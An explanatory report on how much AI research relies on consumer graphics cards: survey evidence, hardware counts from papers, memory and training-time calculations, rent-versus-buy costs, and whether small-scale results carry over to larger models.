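| Perlmutter | Operations at 16 bits | 0.5%, possibly much more | 2024 |
| Perlmutter | Jobs that look like AI | roughly 9–15% | 2025 |
| NERSC, before Perlmutter | Workload using four machine-learning packages | under 0.3% | 2017 |
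| El Capitan and Venado | Any | – | – |
| LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER, Alps and Fugaku | Any | – | – |
| Isambard-AI | Any | –, but built for AI | – |

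## Counting how many AI researchers rely on consumer hardware

Plenty of AI research is done without a company's campus or a public supercomputer, and one of the field's most influential results came from two gaming cards. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, on two Nvidia GTX 580s. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, so they split the network between the two, and training took five to six days. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest, with the right label missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

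AlexNet is weak evidence about research today because consumer hardware was much closer to the best available when it was trained. A gaming card was about as fast at 32-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Two GTX 580s running at full speed for six days could perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training Grok 4 took at least 300 million times as many.

### Three ways to count

One can find out how many researchers still rely on consumer GPUs by asking them, checking the hardware listed in their papers, or working from chip sales.

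Surveying researchers is the most direct method, but responding is voluntary, and researchers who are short of GPUs have more reason to answer questions about them. Having access to consumer hardware also differs from relying on it. A student with a gaming card and a share of a university cluster relies on the card only if their main experiments run on it. A survey therefore has to ask what other hardware respondents can use.

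Reading papers covers far more research at little cost. But many papers don't name their hardware, and those that do may leave out failed experiments. This method also counts productive groups many times and misses students who haven't published yet.

Chip sales are useful for estimating the world's total computing capacity, but they are almost no help in counting the researchers who use consumer hardware. Most gaming cards go to people who play games, and shops don't record which buyers train models. Researchers also buy used cards, which don't show up as new sales. No one seems to have estimated the number of these researchers from sales data.

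### What academics had in 2024

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academic AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared between universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries answered, and about 60% of them were PhD students. These were the most popular GPUs, with prices from September 2024 and speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

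| GPU | Type | Price | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Desktop | $1,300 | 24 GB | 70 |
| A6000 | Workstation | $4,800 | 48 GB | 150 |
| A100 | Data centre | $19,000 | 80 GB | 310 |

Only the RTX 3090 is a consumer GPU in the strict sense. The A6000 is a professional card that fits in an office computer, and some people count it as consumer hardware because it doesn't need a data centre.

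The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only five people (10%) had access to H100s. Nearly all respondents depended on their university's GPUs, since 85% had no budget for renting them in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their access at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to three days for GPUs.

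At one extreme, a professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in one desktop computer and no cluster. At the other, a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues don't report how many respondents had only desktop or workstation GPUs, but their results set an upper limit. They found that 50% more respondents had access to data-centre GPUs than to desktop or workstation ones. The share without data-centre GPUs would be highest if nobody had both kinds, in which case 30 people had data-centre GPUs and 20 (40%) had only the others. If the 50% figure compares data-centre GPUs with desktop and workstation cards separately, the limit rises to 56%. The true share is probably well below either limit, since some respondents surely had both kinds. The exact number could be calculated from the anonymised answers, which the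 researchers released, because the questionnaire asked about each type separately.

The survey is therefore better evidence that academics have few GPUs than that they rely on consumer GPUs. It also covered only 50 people, so even if they had been a random sample, the share of academics with H100s could have been anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

### Talent and data before computing

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger survey, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) carried out mainly in June 2022. The researchers listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, together 1.7% of the list. The paper reports more than 500 participants, while CSET's summary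 reports more than 400, presumably because the summary leaves out the partial responses.

Respondents rated how much different factors had mattered to their most significant project of the past five years. They also said what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled.

| | Very or extremely important to the project | First priority for extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 90% | 52% |
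| Large amounts of computing | 52% | about 20% |
| Data | 51% | about 20% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing. Over the previous two years, 43% had not rejected any projects for lack of computing.

Academics spent significantly less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the GPU-hours they used. One likely reason is that academics more often used computers their institution already owned (82%, compared with 52% in industry), so they may have reported a cost of zero.

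Similar GPU-hours can represent different amounts of computing, because an A100 does more than four times as many 16-bit operations in an hour as an RTX 3090. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs, but the survey didn't cover this, so it can't show how many researchers relied on consumer hardware. It shows only that computing wasn't the main obstacle for most respondents.

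### Why the two surveys leave different impressions

The CSET survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed a lot since. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that among papers from eight leading conferences, the share about foundation models, such as large language models, rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. In the CSET survey, the people who used the most computing were also the most worried about getting enough, and that group has probably grown since.

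The two surveys also sampled different groups. CSET wrote to a broad list that included people in robotics, computer vision and industry. Khandelwal and colleagues reached people through their own networks, and a survey about GPU access may have attracted people who were frustrated with theirs. Both surveys probably include too few people from poorer institutions, where researchers are likely to rely most on consumer cards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that about 71% of the users of US national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 came from universities in the top research category.

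But the surveys differ most in their questions. CSET asked people to compare computing with talent and data, while Khandelwal and colleagues asked whether they had enough computing. A researcher can need talent more than computing and still not have enough computing. The results are close on the more similar questions. In the CSET survey, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing, and in the later survey, 66% were at best moderately satisfied with their access.

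The best arguments for CSET's conclusion are that its list was much larger and more systematic, and that extra GPUs don't help a group with nobody to run the experiments. One respondent chose projects that didn't need much computing and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

That remark also supports the opposite view. Researchers who have adapted to a few GPUs never plan large training runs, so they have none to reject. Counting rejected projects would understate how much a lack of computing power shapes research. Academics in the CSET survey were also more likely than people in industry to say that their computing needs had grown faster than their access.

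The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues is the better guide to what hardware academics have in 2026, despite its small sample, because it is more recent and covered specific GPUs. CSET's survey is better evidence of what researchers would do with more money, though their answers may have changed since 2022. There doesn't seem to be a newer survey of which GPUs academics can use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2024 figures of four GPUs and no cloud budget for 85% of respondents.

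The closest thing to an update is a late-2024 survey in which Hao and colleagues asked 229 authors what hardware each paper had used. Roughly half or more of the projects in each year had used one to four GPUs.

### Hardware named in papers

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), part of an annual review of the field, is the largest count of hardware mentions in papers. It projects 49,339 mentions of AI chips in open research papers for the year, based on counts up to 1 June. The table's last column gives each chip's share of the total.

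| Chip | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 15,327 | 31% |
| H100 and H200 | 9,823 | 20% |
| RTX 4090 | 6,557 | 13% |
| B100, B200 and B300 | 902 | 2% |
| Other Nvidia chips | 12,106 | 25% |
| Apple | 998 | 2% |
| All others | 3,626 | 7% |

The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, so consumer GPUs account for at least 13% of mentions. The other Nvidia chips include more gaming cards, such as the RTX 3090 and the new 50 series, but also the Jetson, a small computer for robots, and old data-centre GPUs such as the V100. If all of these were consumer cards, the share would be 38%. The true share is probably not close to 38%, because the V100 is still in use and the Jetson is popular in robotics. Counting Apple's chips as consumer hardware would add two percentage points.

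These are shares of mentions, so a paper that names both an A100 and an RTX 4090 presumably counts twice. The index also tracks only selected chips. The list in Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* has no workstation cards such as the A6000 and only a few gaming cards. The charts in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) have newer numbers, with actual counts up to 1 September.

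Reliance on gaming cards also varies by field. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* sorted 6,356 papers by topic. Among the papers that named an RTX 4090, work on 3D models was overrepresented and work on large language models was underrepresented. An estimate based only on language model papers would therefore probably understate the use of consumer hardware across AI as a whole.

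The main weakness of all such counts is that many papers don't name the hardware they used. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences and found that half named no identifiable GPU model. That share fell from about 70% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

Hao and colleagues found a much lower rate of reporting in foundation-model papers, only 16.5% of which gave the number of GPUs. For the type of GPU, their paper gives 16.8% in one place and 24.2% in another. The figure for the number of GPUs is low partly because the language model they used to read the papers missed some of the numbers. In a check of 312 papers, it found the number of GPUs in 116, while human readers found it in 172. If it missed the same share in the full collection, about 24% of the papers gave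 the number.

Even the GPU counts that papers state are often too low. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, and 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. Some had not counted experiments that were cut from the final version.

It seems unlikely that most AI papers used consumer cards, even counting those that named no hardware. Suppose 43% of all AI papers named none, as in language processing in 2025, and 13 to 38% of the rest used consumer cards. Between two-thirds and nearly all of the papers that named no hardware would then have to have used consumer cards to make a majority. But some of these papers are theoretical, and others come from companies with large machines.

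Other researchers use a company's model over the internet. Chen and colleagues point out that such work can depend on a lot of computing even when the researchers have no GPUs of their own. For example, a researcher who sends requests to Claude from a consumer laptop relies on a data centre.

### What each count can show about "serious" research

People who claim that "serious" AI research does or doesn't need a large machine usually don't define "serious." The evidence supports different answers depending on the definition.

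| What is counted | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People | The typical academic in a 2024 survey could use four GPUs | Many academics work with a few GPUs, not all of them consumer cards |
| Papers | 13–38% of chip mentions are of consumer GPUs | A substantial minority of published research uses consumer GPUs |
| Citations | 68–73% go to the less well-equipped 80% of papers | Influential research doesn't require a large machine |
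| Notable models | Industry made nearly 90% in 2024 | Companies build most of the leading models |
| Computing | A million RTX 3090s would equal 0.4% of world AI capacity | Consumer GPUs supply little of the computing used for AI |

The citation figures come from Chen and colleagues, who ranked language papers from 2020 to 2023 by the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each one reported. The top 20% accounted for 84 to 90% of the total speed, so their average was roughly 20 to 35 times that of the other papers, but they received only 27 to 32% of citations and 20 to 33% of awards.

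Papers that used more hardware tended to get somewhat more citations. Of the top 20% of papers by hardware capability, 14.5% were highly cited, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for topic, conference and team size, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Capability explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. These figures cover only papers that reported both the model and the number of GPUs, and they don't show that buying GPUs leads to more citations.

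They also don't show that gaming cards are enough for influential work. The papers with weaker hardware presumably include many that used one or a few V100s or A100s. By 2025 the median paper with full details reported the equivalent of four A100s, which would cost $76,000 at 2024 prices. That is tiny compared with a company's machine but well beyond a typical gaming computer.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) reports that academia had produced more of the 100 most-cited AI publications than any other sector for three years. But if serious research means building notable models, academia contributes very little. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that Epoch AI found no notable model from academia in 2024. Neither result shows what hardware the researchers used. An academic may have used a gaming card, a university cluster or a public supercomputer.

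Consumer hardware has the smallest role when research is measured by computing power. A later edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a million researchers each had one RTX 3090, their cards would together match about 71,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 alone has about 20 times that capacity. A definition based on computing power would therefore exclude almost everything done on consumer cards, and AlexNet's successors would qualify only if they used a lot of computing power.

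## Working out which AI research fits on consumer hardware

One top consumer GPU can run a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, fine-tune one nearly as large, or train a small one from scratch. Whether a particular experiment fits depends first on memory, because a job that needs more than the GPU has can't start, and then on training time. If one GPU would take too long, several can share the work if they can exchange data fast enough.

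### Memory

Training takes far more memory than running a model. Adam, the most common method for adjusting parameters, keeps two running averages for each one. Ordinary mixed-precision training, which calculates at 16 bits but stores a master copy at 32, therefore needs 16 bytes per parameter:

| What the card stores for each parameter | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter | 16 | 2 |
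| Gradient, which shows how to adjust it | 16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the parameter | 32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of recent gradients | 32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares | 32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory, and training one with 7 billion takes 112 GB. The limit is therefore 1.5 billion parameters on the RTX 3090 and 4090, which have 24 GB, and 2 billion on the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. In practice it is lower, because the card also has to store activations, the intermediate results it uses to calculate the gradients. Activations take up less space if the card processes less text at once and adds up the gradients before each update.

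At 2 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, so a 24 GB card has enough memory to run it but not to train it. A common mistake is to count only this working copy of the parameters when estimating the memory needed for training.

Adapter training avoids most of this cost. The researcher freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. Suppose one of the model's matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and Adam's averages, so:

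Memory = bytes per frozen parameter × model parameters + 16 × adapter parameters

Frozen parameters take 2 bytes each at 16 bits. Storing them at 4 bits reduces this to about 0.54 bytes, the average that Epoch AI uses. This is slightly more than half a byte because the format also stores scaling factors. The table assumes that the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, and leaves out activations.

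| Model parameters | Full training | Adapters, 16-bit model | Adapters, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 2.2 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 15 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 69 GB | 22 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 151 GB | 49 GB |

With 4-bit storage, a 32-billion-parameter model fits on an RTX 5090 and leaves about 10 GB for activations. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since the card converts the numbers back to 16 bits before calculating. Adapters also need a good model to start from, so they don't help with training a new one from scratch.

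### Time

For time, divide the training FLOP by the speed the card actually achieves:

Training time in seconds = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ FLOP/s achieved

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 28 days on consumer hardware running at an assumed 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would take more than 300,000 years.

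At 20 tokens per parameter, training time grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 100 million parameters takes about seven hours to train, while one with 10 billion would take more than seven years even if it fitted in memory.

The assumed speed is reasonable for an RTX 3090, whose 16-bit peak is 7 × 10¹³, but conservative for newer cards. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is a 4-bit rate with sparsity. The 16-bit rate without sparsity is about 419 trillion, or 210 trillion when the card adds up results at 32 bits, as training normally does. At 40% utilisation of that lower rate, an RTX 5090 would finish the 28-day run in about 17 days. The advertised figure, taken at face value, would imply ten hours.

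### Communication between cards

Whether more cards help depends on how much data they have to exchange. Suppose four cards each hold a copy of the 1-billion-parameter model and process different text. They have to average their gradients before each update, and with the usual method each card sends about 3 GB. If they process 500,000 tokens between updates, the calculation takes 15 seconds at the assumed speed.

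Inside one computer, a PCI Express 5 connection can carry about 64 GB per second, so the exchange takes a twentieth of a second and hardly matters. If the cards are in four desktop computers on an ordinary gigabit network, the same exchange takes about 24 seconds, which is longer than the calculation.

The problem is worse when the model is too big for one card, because the cards then have to split it up and send each other its parameters during the calculation, not just gradients at the end. In a survey of academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% said their institution's cluster didn't support jobs on more than one server.

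### Measured times for published models

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long academics would need to retrain well-known models with the original settings. They tested nearly 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and software settings, using about 2,000 GPU-hours. The table gives their best times in days.

| Model | 1 RTX 3090 | 4 RTX 3090s | 8 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 4 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
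| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 41 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 151 | 35 | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 370 | 77 | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1,515 | 485 | 177 | 71 | 31 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | doesn't fit | 1,769 | 1,250 | 170 | 69 |
| RoBERTa, 350 million | 1,070 | 266 | 170 | 100 | 44 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 1,992 | 444 | 304 | 133 | 74 |
| ConvNeXt, 390 million | 154 | 49 | 27 | 16 | 8 |
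| ViT, 325 million | 156 | 45 | 29 | 14 | 7 |

ConvNeXt and ViT recognise images, and the others are language models. RoBERTa is smaller than the second Pythia model but takes seven times as long to train on one card, because its developers used much more text.

The results also show that training slows sharply when GPUs run short of memory. Eight A100s train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model about three times as fast as eight RTX 3090s, roughly matching the difference in their arithmetic speeds. The A100s train the 6.9-billion-parameter model 16 times as fast (77 days against 1,250).

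These times depend on two groups of software methods. The first group makes training faster at no cost to the user:

- Compiling the model turns it into code suited to the particular GPU.
- Ready-made routines such as FlashAttention speed up specific parts of the model.
- A setting called TF32 drops the last 13 bits of 32-bit numbers during multiplication.

The other group saves memory, normally at some cost in speed:

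- Activation checkpointing discards some activations and recalculates them when needed.
- Sharding divides the parameters, gradients and Adam's averages among the cards instead of giving each card a full copy.
- Offloading moves some of this data to the computer's main memory. It probably explains how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which needs 45 GB, ran on one 24 GB card.

Training the Pythia models was on average 4.3 times as fast with the best combination as with default settings. The defaults failed completely in 9 of 20 tests with several GPUs, while the best combinations worked in all 20.

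Most of the speed-up seems to come from the methods that have no trade-offs. Adding the best memory-saving methods made training only about a third faster on average, although it cut the time by up to 71% in some cases, because the freed memory let each card process more text at once. Choosing memory-saving methods at random is risky because the median combination was 1.7 times slower than using none, so it is worth testing them for a few hours before a run that lasts weeks.

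The times in the table are probably too short, though. Pythia's developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Four A100s would have to run at 93% of their peak to finish in 18 days, while the original run reached about 35%. Two RTX 3090s would have to exceed their listed peak to finish in the table's 109 days.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed only a few steps on random data and used them to estimate the length of a full run, and they warn that real runs have extra overhead. At 40% utilisation, the four A100s would need 42 days, close to the 41 days the researchers measured with default settings. It is safer to plan for about twice the times in the table. The claim that current methods need only a third of the original computing is doubtful for the same reason.

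### What consumer cards lack

Consumer cards have little memory mainly because Nvidia chooses to limit it. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090. It has only 11% more active cores but three times the memory (96 GB).

The RTX 5090 also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs, so cards have to communicate over PCI Express. This matters little for four small copies of a model but a lot for a model split across cards.

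Error correction, which repairs bits that flip by accident in memory, is a smaller concern. Nvidia advertises the RTX PRO 5000's memory as "with ECC" (error-correcting code) but doesn't mention ECC in the RTX 5090's specifications. A flipped bit could spoil a long run, but a researcher who saves the model regularly can restart from before the error.

Nvidia also restricts where people can use these cards. Under its February 2025 driver licence, users may run the software for GeForce, its consumer line, only on hardware they own, and the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment". Another clause forbids commercial hosting. The data-centre rule dates from 2017, when TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* reported it as new. The rule applies to the driver, but the cards are of little use for AI without it.

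Nvidia's licence clearly allows gaming cards in an office desktop computer. A rack of them in a university's server room is harder to judge, because the licence doesn't define "datacenter". It does let universities give students and staff access over a secure network, so sharing the cards isn't a problem in itself. Anyone planning such a rack should ask Nvidia or buy workstation cards.

Some companies rent out gaming cards anyway. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a Chinese platform charges 1.92 yuan (about $0.27) an hour for an RTX 4090, and that a Chinese university charges 1.2 yuan. The platform's offer seems to conflict with Nvidia's standard licence, unless the two companies have a separate agreement.

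### Buying a card or renting a chip

Consumer cards are no longer cheap. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 at $1,999, and shops once sold it for slightly less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* put the lowest US price at $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier, and attributed the rise to AI data centres taking much of the memory supply. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090 at Newegg, a large US retailer, cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. In Germany, the cheapest still cost €7,176, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), even though prices had just fallen by 10 to 19% from their two-week highs.

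Rents have risen too, though much less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $2.74 an hour for actual H100 rentals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. The table's prices of $4.50 and $1.80 are from Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*. The last two columns are for the run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, at 40% utilisation.

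| Option | Price per hour | Hours for $6,599 | Length of run | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, average rental | $2.74 | 2,410 | 3.5 days | $230 |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $4.50 | 1,470 | 3.5 days | $380 |
| RTX PRO 6000, Nebius on demand | $1.80 | 3,670 | 7 days | $300 |
| Own RTX 5090 | – | – | 17 days | electricity only |

An H100 trains about twice as fast as an RTX PRO 6000, so which is cheaper depends on the rent. At Nebius' prices, the run costs less on the RTX PRO 6000, but renting an H100 at the average price costs even less. The RTX PRO 6000 is more than twice as fast as the RTX 5090, mainly because it keeps its full 16-bit speed when adding up results at 32 bits. Buying an RTX 5090 pays off after about 17 to 29 such runs, or 9 to 16 months of nonstop use. This estimate excludes electricity and the rest of the computer, which would lengthen the payback time, and the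 card's resale value, which would shorten it.

Renting is therefore better for an occasional training run. The calculation is different for someone who needs a GPU all day but seldom keeps it busy, for instance to write and test code, because hours of access matter more to them than speed. The card costs as much as renting an RTX PRO 6000 around the clock for about 150 days, or 46 days at its launch price.

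Nebius also offers H100s from $0.79 an hour if the customer lets it interrupt the job. At that price the example run would cost under $70, but the price can change every 15 minutes. Rents may also be starting to fall. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract prices for renting the newer B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10% in November.

### What different kinds of research need

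Academics mostly use GPUs for work other than training large models. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80% of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% trained language or other general-purpose models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

| Kind of research | Example | Fits on one consumer card? |
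|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on small models | Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools (2025) | Yes |
| Evaluation | Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models (2026) | Yes, often without a GPU |
| Fine-tuning | s1-32B (2025) | With adapters and 4-bit storage |
| New architectures | Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | Small versions |
| Pre-training at scale | Grok 4 (2025) | No |

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic demonstrated its interpretability tools on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters and a version of Meta's Llama with about 1 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the Gemma model takes up about 5 GB, which leaves plenty of room on a gaming card for its activations.

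Evaluation can need even less hardware. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that combines many test results. A researcher can also test a company's model over the internet without owning a GPU.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1-32B by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 worked answers to hard questions. They adjusted all of its roughly 33 billion parameters, which takes more than 500 GB of memory, and used 16 H100s for 26 minutes. That is about 7 H100-hours, which would cost $20 to $30 at current rental prices. An RTX 5090 could probably do a similar amount of computing within a day or two, but only by training adapters on a 4-bit copy of the model, and the long answers would leave little memory to spare.

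The Tiny Recursive Model solves puzzles by repeatedly improving its own answer. Its 7 million parameters need only about 0.1 GB of memory during training. Training time is the bigger obstacle. The published instructions for one set of puzzles are written for four H100s running for about three days, and an RTX 5090 would need nearly two months.

Pre-training at scale is the only kind of research in the table that can't be done on consumer hardware. Even a model that runs well on a consumer card can be impossible to train on one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, but the company trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. At 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, one card would need about 4,500 years to do that training.

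### How far single-card models lag the frontier

The best models that fit on one consumer card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to August 2025. It compared the two groups' trends on four measures:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
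| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' choices between two answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, and by July the best score was 87%.

To decide which models fit, Epoch AI added up the memory needed for the parameters at 4 bits each, about 2 GB of overhead, and about 7 GB of working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens. By this estimate, an RTX 4090 can run models of up to about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 up to 40 billion. But models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens, which takes about 16 GB of working memory. The limits then fall to roughly 11 and 25 billion, which excludes many of the best models in the comparison. Some techniques reduce this working memory, so the limits may fall by less in practice.

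Public tests may also overstate these models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models of any size, meaning those anyone can download, lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. If single-card models also fall four months further behind on private tests, their lag is about 10 to 16 months. It could be longer, since Epoch AI believes small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

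There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate for models that fit on one card. For open models of any size, Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025. Open models have therefore not closed the gap, and single-card models probably haven't either.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that most new AI abilities will be widely available within a year, which makes them harder to regulate. The consumer graphics card the analysis assumed has since nearly tripled in price, so fewer people can afford it. Still, a researcher who has one can study abilities that only the leading companies' models had about a year earlier.

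### Do small-scale findings carry over?

Critics of small-scale research are partly right that a result from a 1-billion-parameter model may not hold for one trained with a million times as much computing. How much this matters depends on what the researcher measured.

Average prediction error carries over best from small models to large ones. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. Not all of those models were small by the standards of consumer hardware, however. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, a training run at that upper limit would occupy one consumer graphics card for more than a year.

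Comparisons between methods carry over fairly well to somewhat larger models. In a 2025 project called DataDecide, the Allen Institute for AI trained models on 25 different collections of text. In about 80% of comparisons between two collections, the one that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a 1-billion-parameter one. A small run would take about three days on a consumer card and a large one nearly five months, so the small runs are a useful shortcut. But the large runs used only about 44 times as much computing as the small ones, so the results don't show how often the rankings would hold for a model as large as Grok 4.

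Small-scale results have misled AI researchers before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models rather than more training text. Two years later, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement to OpenAI's method of counting parameters, which distorts the trend mainly in small models.

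The objection is strongest for abilities that small models don't have. Researchers can't study how a model plans a week of programming work by using one that can't finish an hour of it. They can sometimes avoid this problem by running a larger open model instead of training a small one, but they are then limited to models that others have trained.

Large experiments can also mislead, because few people can afford to repeat them with one thing changed at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, and it took about three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. More researchers can afford to run such experiments on small models.

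The best answer to the objection is to test an idea at several model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, training models with 100, 200 and 400 million parameters takes about six days in total on one card. If the benefit shrinks as the models get larger, it will probably disappear in large models. If it stays the same or grows, the idea can be tested at 1 billion parameters on a rented H100 for a few hundred dollars, plus the same again for a comparison model trained without it.
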